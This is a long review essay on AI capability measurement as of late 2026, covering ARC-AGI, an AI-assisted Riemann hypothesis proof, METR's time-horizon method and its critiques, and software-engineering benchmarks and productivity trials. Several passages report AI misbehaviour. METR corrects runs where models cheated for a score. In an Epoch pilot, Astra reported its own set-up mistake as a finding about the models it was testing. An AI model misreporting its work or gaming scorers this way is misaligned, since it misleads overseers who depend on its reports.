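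*Leaderboard*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes these versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", in contrast to ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to explore. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that at each step a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need when they first play the game, so a system can lose points by taking more actions than people do as well as by getting stuck.

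Frontier models scored no more than 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 opened in March 2026, and the best score had reached only 7.78% by July. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November. These figures are for the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With an adapter that also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, the two models scored 99.9% and 100%.

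Some of the earlier failures on ARC-AGI-3 happened because models lost their previous reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress the older parts. Zeng and colleagues scored 99% on the public games with models released before Astra. Their harness had a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They did not change the models' weights, but they could study the public games while designing the harness.

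### Preparation or general ability

Such gains could mean that models have become better learners, or that people have become better at preparing them for ARC. Once a format is public, a developer can generate any number of similar puzzles and train on them. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the 2026 contests, which limit entrants to modest hardware, and that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, though a network that small is very unlikely to be a general thinker.

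The strongest entries also took a great deal of engineering. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on an open language model that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards for the two tests, and credits many separate design and training choices. Marcus would find some support in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, whose solver has no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it did better than either system alone.

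Preparation explains Astra's results less fully. Its score came from games that differ from the public ones, and it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The adapter gives the model a working memory, which human players already have, and contains nothing specific to puzzles.

The skeptics' best evidence is how systems perform when the test changes. An early version of o3 scored about 76% on the first ARC test in December 2024, but five months later the released version scored 3% on the second. A person who had mastered the first set of puzzles would not have dropped so far. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet it did very badly at simple games until someone changed its settings. On the other hand, each version of the ARC test has taken less time to beat. The first took five years, the second less than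 two, and the third about six months if scores with the adapter count.

*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats Chollet's 2024 complaint that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field towards language models. Systems built around language models have since mastered puzzles he designed to defeat them, so the complaint now depends on the guess that another approach would have been even faster.

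His definition of intelligence is harder to test. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra is efficient once a game begins, but counting its actions leaves out the enormous amount of text it was trained on. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require systems to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones. Existing models' scores on the day it opens will be better evidence of general ability than their successors' scores a year later, because nobody will have had the chance to prepare.

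### Recombination and the Riemann hypothesis

Another common objection is that language models only recombine what they have seen. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this objection a slogan in 2021 when they called such models "stochastic parrots". If the objection is right, a model should be little help with a famous problem whose solution nobody has written down.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It states that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which is equivalent to the tightest possible bound on the error in estimating how many primes there are up to a given size. In August 2026 Anthropic described how an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove it. The model failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. That month Schneier on Security's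 *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis that he and Claude had found together, and software has checked every step.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of who did what. According to Alpöge, he chose the direction, which was to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

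He gives one example for specialists. The proof grew out of a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. Stepanov's method depends on zeros that count several times over, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude looked for one in a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain of length √*X* for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. Alpöge says Claude made tens of such contributions.

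Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but argues that current AI could not have reached it alone. Claude's failure in August is consistent with that claim. But the model may have improved by November, so comparing the two attempts can't separate Alpöge's contribution from any improvement in the model.

The proof does recombine known ideas in a weak sense, as mathematicians' proofs also do. The stronger claim, that a model can't go beyond combinations people have already worked out, is no longer tenable. An intermediate claim is that a person still has to supply the main idea. This proof doesn't refute that claim, because Alpöge supplied much of the main idea. Hardly anyone foresaw even this much. Mowshowitz notes that forecasts on the site Metaculus put the solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and around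 2035 just before the announcement.

The proof's wider importance depends on whether the method works outside mathematics. Marcus points out that it relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years translating into Lean. Medicine and business have nothing similar. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a feat of brute force that led to little else. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster drew the same comparison for the opposite purpose in September, after OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. In Scientific American's report, he calls that result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" that should make mathematicians think about where to go next. (He also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work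 by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.)

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Marcus has said since 2024 that checkable fields would benefit most. They largely agree about where progress will be fastest, but disagree about how much of the work that matters is checkable. Software engineering includes plenty of work that is easy to check and plenty that isn't. A computer can test code in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether the company should have built the product.

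### Experience and learning on the job

A system that can solve any problem with a clear test might still be unable to learn from a week of ordinary work. Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's essay on general methods, but he surprised many of them in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel by calling language models a dead end. In his view, they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and they have no goal in the world that would make one action better than another. He wants agents that keep learning from the results of their own actions, as animals do, and he expects them to overtake systems that start from human text.

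The history of Go gives Sutton some support. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, beat the version of AlphaGo that had started from human games. But Go has exact rules, so a program can easily play millions of games, and nobody can simulate an office that well. Human text gives a model a starting point from which trial and error has some chance of success. Developers now add a good deal of reinforcement learning, which supplies goals and consequences of a kind, though mostly on tasks that software can score and only before the model's release. The Riemann proof doesn't count against Sutton, because he had already said that mathematics is different, since a system can work out consequences there without observing the world.

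Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 to found his own company, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and said that another student who does well after practising for 100 hours will probably have the better career. He also described a model that introduced a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brought back the first when asked to fix the second. He thought an age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and that scaling models up a hundredfold would improve them but not transform them.

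Models have changed a great deal in the year since, but much of the change seems to come from better methods, so his prediction about scale alone remains untested. He seems to have been right that research would matter more. The evidence on generalisation is mixed. He would expect the sharp fall in o3's score from one version of ARC to another, but not Astra's quick play in games it had never seen.

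Patel had made a related objection in June 2025. He wrote that language models do many tasks well at the first attempt but don't get better at a particular job over months, which is most of what makes an employee valuable. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, a method he said would never produce a saxophonist. He guessed that AI would learn on the job as easily as people do by about 2032, and he has since moved that date earlier.

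The obvious remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the model works, but training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2023 Skalse listed this as a problem that would probably take a new idea to solve, though perhaps not a complicated one. Developers have mostly had models keep notes instead. Frieder's agents, for example, never change their weights during a game. They write confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, and reread the files when they run out of room for earlier text.

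This is enough to learn a game in a few hours. Whether it's enough for a job depends, to return to Dreyfus's distinction, on how much of the job people can put into words. An engineer who has spent a year on a large program can sense which parts are likely to break, but could write down only some of the reasons. Relying on notes alone may hurt a model's performance, since Astra scored 70.3% when it had only its notes and 100% when it could keep its reasoning. But keeping the reasoning saves text rather than skill, and no ARC game lasts for months. A company can also gather records from thousands of jobs and train its next model on them, which no human employee could do. Such training might make up for slow learning on each job, at least where many jobs are alike.

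### Which objections have survived

Later systems have refuted the most definite objections about text and symbols. A network can acquire everyday common sense without written rules or a body, invent a notation and reason with it, and contribute steps to a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859.

Other objections now rest on new tests. Chollet's ARC tests have moved from fixed puzzles to unexplained games, and the next will test invention. Marcus now focuses less on whether networks can use symbols than on whether they use them reliably when nothing checks their answers. These changes are honest, since each new ARC test revealed a weakness that the previous one had missed. But systems have beaten each test faster than the one before, so anyone who was confident that the last test would stay unbeaten has reason to be less confident about the next.

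The remaining objections are that current systems lack physical skill, need too much experience to learn, struggle to improve over months on one job, and show weak judgement when feedback is slow or unclear, as agents do in software research tasks. Only the lack of physical skill is plainly irrelevant to a software engineer's work. These weaknesses leave the current-methods premise unproven, but they don't refute it, because nobody has shown that current methods can't overcome them.

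## How the length of software tasks is measured

Systems have reached the top score on each ARC test, so none of those tests can compare models released several years apart. That requires a scale with no maximum. The most widely used one comes from the evaluation group METR, which rates a model by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks it can complete. Most forecasts of automated software engineering start from METR's graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling the graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR's measure is much narrower than people who share the graph often assume. They often take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

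### From timed experts to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

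METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has five steps.

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has complete instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
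3. A model in a harness attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it got its score by cheating, and correct the results.
4. Software fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

Each task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

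The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a human takes, in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. A more capable model has a higher *a*, and *b* is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The software finds the *a* and *b* that best fit the model's successes and failures. Setting the left side to zero gives a 50% horizon of 2^(*a*/*b*). An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((*a* − 1.39)/*b*).

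Suppose a model has *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128, minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. It has a 92% chance of completing an 8-minute task, a 77% chance for a 32-minute task and a 23% chance for an 8.5-hour task.

A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the first set of tasks was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could tell beforehand which tasks the model would succeed at could rely on it for far more than the horizon suggests.

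In a summary of the original paper, METR (2025) suggested that task length predicts success because agents usually have the skills for each step but have trouble stringing many steps together. That fits the way small errors accumulated in the Tower of Hanoi. But when models answered questions about videos, METR found little relation between how long a task takes humans and whether models succeed at it.

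### From minutes to a working week

The 2025 paper reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies it by 3.3 a year. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, five of which appear here in minutes:

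| Model | First set of tasks | January 2026 set | Confidence interval, January set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

On the new tasks, estimates fell for the oldest models METR retested and rose for the newest, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 on the first set of tasks, and 89 days for models released since 2024. Over the whole period it stayed at 196 days, but METR had not run the models from before 2023 on the new tasks and used their old estimates. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting that affected these figures.

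The January set soon became too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model succeeded at so many of the tasks that few were left for finding the limit of its ability. Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter, METR described the set as nearly saturated, and since May its page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

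METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. These figures fit the earlier measurements fairly well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in late 2025, and nine or ten months of doubling at that rate would raise that to 30 to 37 hours.

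A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is about half the original seven months but longer than the 89 days that METR calculated in January for models since 2024. So whether progress has sped up again this year depends on which earlier figure one compares it with.

### How well METR knows the human times

METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and used estimates for the rest. Across the whole set, about 29% of tasks had no usable human times. The newest models succeed at nearly all the short tasks, so their horizons depend mostly on the long ones. If the estimates for the long tasks are twice the time an expert would need, those horizons are roughly twice as long as they should be.

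Even the measured times are open to question, and the known biases point in different directions. METR thinks its times are probably too long for an experienced employee, because its contractors, like new hires or freelancers, had never seen the project before. But METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who were slow and gave up.

In a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler treated the human times as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every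 task's time by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, which leaves the growth rate unchanged.

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger contractors, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for. If so, the measured times for those tasks are shorter than an ordinary expert would need, and the horizon has grown faster than the graph shows.

The small number of tasks makes it hard to compare two particular models. In 2025 the best models had horizons of between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, points out that METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Their topics were public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. A reader replied that the trend rests on six years of models and on similar trends in other sets of tasks. This is a good defence of the trend, but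 not of the scores of single models. GPT-5's measured horizon was 55% longer on METR's second set of tasks than on its first, although the model had not changed.

### Whether the method makes the line straight

METR plots horizons on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, and the points fall close to a straight line. Some critics suspect that the method helps produce this line, because the formula uses the logarithm of *t*. If the model in the example improves from *a* = 4.2 to 4.8, its horizon doubles from 128 to 256 minutes, and another 0.6 doubles it again. Steady improvement in *a* therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon. If the formula used *t* itself, the same improvement would add a fixed number of minutes each time.

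*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) generalizes this objection. It argues that saying AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of "better", as each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of "hotter", and that no measure of AI ability has such units.

The objection is right about the word "exponential", but the logarithm is not an arbitrary choice. Using it assumes that going from one hour to two lowers a model's chance of success about as much as going from ten hours to twenty, which can be tested against the results. The fitting also doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force models released at regular intervals to improve by regular amounts.

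In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian checked the claim against METR's results for 26 models. They replaced log₂ *t* with a flexible curve that could bend to fit the data but never go down. They fitted the curve to four-fifths of the groups of related tasks at a time and used it to predict results on the remaining fifth. It predicted better than the best version of METR's method on all twelve measures they used.

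The new curve is close to a straight line for most lengths, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A typical half-hour task in METR's set is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on the graph. The estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them several years old, moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

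The two statisticians do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's general ability on the tasks, the equivalent of *a*, the points almost coincided with METR's graph after rescaling. METR's straight line may therefore show steady growth in ability more accurately than it shows growth in hours. They warn that tasks longer than about 30 hours, the current maximum, could also have flat or steep stretches. A forecast about month-long tasks assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested range.

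METR had noticed some of these problems. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), Kwa wrote that a more flexible curve would be better, but that METR wanted a method people could easily understand, and that the 80% horizon had been something of an afterthought. The formula has only *a* and *b* to adjust, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a model starts to succeed at a few very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and drops below 80% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon can therefore fall even though the model has not got worse at anything.

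*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a stronger criticism of the same figure, arguing that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower a model's reliability more than the easy ones raise it. The correction hardly changes the conclusions about dates, since the horizon grows tenfold in a year at the present pace. METR's curve already partly averages over hard and easy tasks, so the size of the correction depends on the statistical model. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry considers letting difficulty vary separately from human time and judges this relatively unlikely to push the results outside the confidence intervals. Those intervals are as wide as 5 to 66 hours, however, so a large change could still fall within them.

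The same critique argues that the data fit several kinds of growth about equally well, including growth that keeps speeding up. METR compared some of these in 2025 and found that an exponential fitted better than either a straight line in hours or a curve that rises to infinity by a certain date. These curves stay close together over the years already measured but are enormously far apart a few years later.

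Another critic thinks METR's measure makes models look too weak. People also fail more often at long tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's contractors. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's over the same period. Comparing models with people is sensible, but a small change in a model's curve can change the result greatly. Suppose the contractors' curve has *a* = 3.0 and *b* = 0.4. The example model with *a* = 4.2 matches them at 64 minutes. If *a* rises to 4.8, the crossing point rises eightfold to 512 minutes, while the 50% horizon only doubles. Contractors may also abandon a long task because they are bored or badly paid, which an employee would be less free to do.

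### Tidy tasks and untidy ones

A more basic complaint is that METR's tasks are too tidy. The instructions contain everything the solver needs, nobody else is involved, and a program can score the answer. METR agrees that most jobs aren't like this. In its first paper, it found that models did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that models' scores drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model might handle a week of programming but only a few minutes of some other kind of work.

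Records from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large even for technical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from test scores with those OpenAI and Google derived from their own internal use. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, results on the tidy tasks overstate the speed of progress as well as its level.

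The size of the gap is uncertain because the larger figures are conversions from a general ability index, not METR's own measurements, and four months is a short time for establishing a growth rate. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks at work are impossible. This matters at the 80% level because no system can succeed 80% of the time if more than one task in five is impossible or too vague to complete.

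METR's November update was partly an attempt to measure less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks resemble the stage of research before there are results to check, when someone has to decide which experiment is worth running or which argument deserves an answer.

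The models are improving at this too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas a year earlier the best were "clearly below the bar". This is consistent with the researchers' verdict only if the bar marks passable work rather than work they would use, and by Faisal's account no model clears it at all. Either way, the models have improved, but the rate is hard to measure because these ratings aren't in hours, and nobody can say whether the next step, to designs that METR would use, is as large as the last one. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a frequent critic of bold claims for AI, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

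### What a longer horizon owes to resources

Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the horizon rose from a few minutes to about 40 hours, a factor of roughly 700. Developers achieved this by training networks, without any theory of how engineers think. For work that a program can score, this strongly supports the learnability and current-methods premises, because a method close to its limits would probably not keep doubling the length of the tasks it can handle. It is much weaker evidence that the quantity of resources caused the rise.

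METR plots the horizon against calendar time, which makes it hard to tell why the horizon grew. Over the same years developers used more compute, found better methods and gathered far more examples of programming work, and anything that rose steadily would correlate with the horizon just as well. At its recent pace the horizon grew tenfold a year while effective compute grew ten- to thirtyfold, so someone could conclude that the horizon grows nearly in proportion to effective compute. But someone who thought training data mattered most could draw a similar graph for data. Separating the causes would take a set of models that differ in only one of them, and nobody trains leading models that way because each costs too much to use for a controlled experiment.

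Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers had prioritized these fields, where results are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that other fields may not have sped up in the same way.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives an explanation based on compute. Reinforcement learning at first used a tiny share of training computation, so developers could expand it much faster than their budgets. For example, they can multiply a 1% share by fifty without buying more chips, but they can at most double a share that has already reached half. The post therefore predicted that growth would fall from about tenfold a year towards the older threefold rate in 2026 or 2027.

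By November 2026 growth was still about tenfold. The explanation could still be right, since 2027 is yet to come, but the growth fits at least as well with Kaplan's statement that better methods have contributed most of the recent progress. It might also reflect the help AI systems now give their developers.

The compute used to run a model complicates the comparison further. A newer model may complete a longer task partly because it writes and rereads far more text while working, and METR checks that each model has a large enough allowance to do so. A longer horizon achieved this way does depend on resources, but the user pays for them again on every task. Tom Cunningham's survey of alternative measures, listed in METR's *Notes* for July 2026, covers ways of comparing agents as spending on them changes. A graph of performance against spending could show whether an agent can now complete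 a week-long task for less than an engineer's weekly wage, which the time horizon does not measure.

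## From finishing tasks to doing an engineer's job

An agent that completes a week-long task for less than a week's wages could still be a poor replacement for an engineer, because an engineer's job is more than a series of well-described tasks. People who argue about whether AI is as good as human software engineers often have different standards in mind.

1. The benchmark standard: the system scores highly on a published set of problems.
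2. The task standard: it completes a piece of work that somebody else has chosen and described. The time horizon measures this.
3. The project standard: it keeps a piece of software going for months, while the requirements change and its own early decisions start to cause trouble.
4. The job standard: a company could give it an engineer's post, which includes deciding what to build and answering for the result.

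Human-level software engineering means meeting the job standard. The leading models have met the benchmark standard on many older tests, and they meet the task standard about half the time on tidy tasks that take a person a week. Two people who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether AI "can do software engineering" because they are using different standards.

### One request, from complaint to maintenance

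Suppose a company sells appointment software to dentists. One practice complains that patients keep missing appointments, and asks whether the software could send reminders by text as well as email. An engineer could build that in a day or two. Instead she phones a few practices and learns that most of the missing patients had moved their appointments by phone, and that the software had then sent them reminders with the old time, which text messages would have repeated.

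| Stage | What has to happen | Whether software can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the need | Learn why patients miss appointments | No, because the test would have to contain the answer |
| Choosing a design | Decide which part of the program should send reminders | Hardly, since a poor choice may cause no trouble for years |
| Writing the code | Send a corrected reminder when an appointment moves | Yes, in seconds |
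| Meeting unstated requirements | Send nothing at 3 a.m. or to patients who opted out, and never mention the treatment | Yes, once somebody has thought of each one |
| Releasing it | Try it at a few practices, then at all of them | Crashes yes, confused receptionists no |
| Judging the result | Find out whether patients miss fewer appointments | Partly, but the count takes months and has other causes |
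| Maintaining it | Keep it working when the phone company changes its system | Each repair yes, but not how hard the next one will be |

An agent that took a request literally could pass every test and still make the product worse. The stages of an engineer's job that software can check quickly are also the easiest to train an agent to do.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Most coding benchmarks cover only writing code. SWE-bench Verified, for years the usual one, gives a model real problems from open-source projects and runs automatic tests on its repairs. METR's *Notas de investigación*, an index of its research notes, reports a March 2026 check which found that the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests.

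Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark around that decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, asked whether a maintainer would merge a change, meaning accept it into the project. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the October version. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and marking criteria. They based the tasks on projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each one. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero, and the others get a weighted total. A model could therefore score 45% by getting zero on 40% of its attempts and earning three-quarters of the marks on the rest, so the score is not the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

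FrontierCode's instructions are deliberately incomplete. They might mention a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part. A thorough engineer would look for it there and fix both. For contrast, Cognition quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which requires a program at least 5,000 times faster than an existing one and lists the awkward cases it must handle and the features it can omit.

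On FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and the next model, Grok 4.7, 28.6%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Results on older tests look very different. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Fable 5.1 scores 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 50.9% on FrontierCode 1.1, the previous version. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, came within about three points of Astra on version 1.1 but fell 19 points behind on version 2.0. Cognition published this unfavourable comparison itself, which suggests it wasn't trying to flatter its product.

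It is still uncertain how far a score of 45% is from what a good engineer would get. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because reviewers found faults in the accepted change. Human work that maintainers had merged might therefore lose marks too, and most engineers would probably score below 100%. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside review of the earlier version, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

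Open-source code is also public, so a model may have seen some of it in training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on code that the firm licensed from private companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. The test has only ten tasks, so two or three unusual ones could change that figure a lot, but it is no higher than the FrontierCode scores.

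### A research group tests AI on its own work

Epoch AI came closer to the job standard by giving models work that its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

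Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not put AI 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In a pilot experiment, for example, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

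In November Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for employees, not even the two in the title, which led Epoch's general index of ability.

The standard is strict in one respect, because new employees rarely get everything right on the first attempt and their colleagues send work back. But an employee who reported a set-up mistake as a discovery would need close supervision, which takes up the time that automation was meant to save. Average scores also understate how much the job has changed. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, the average could stay at 65% while people do less and less of the work.

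### The productivity trials

Companies mostly use AI to help engineers, not to replace them, and randomised trials can measure how much it helps. METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial is now dated, because the best models of the time had time horizons of about an hour, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

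METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

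METR did not trust these figures, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding issues that would take 20 hours without AI but that AI could finish in two.

A developer might have eight five-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and two 20-hour tasks that it cuts to two hours each. If she submits only the eight, the trial will show no effect, although AI would reduce her whole workload from 80 hours to 44. Because this kind of selection can hide savings, METR regarded its estimates as a probable lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, found time savings of between 5% and 25% for different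 tasks and developers. Its overall figure of about 20% relies on assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

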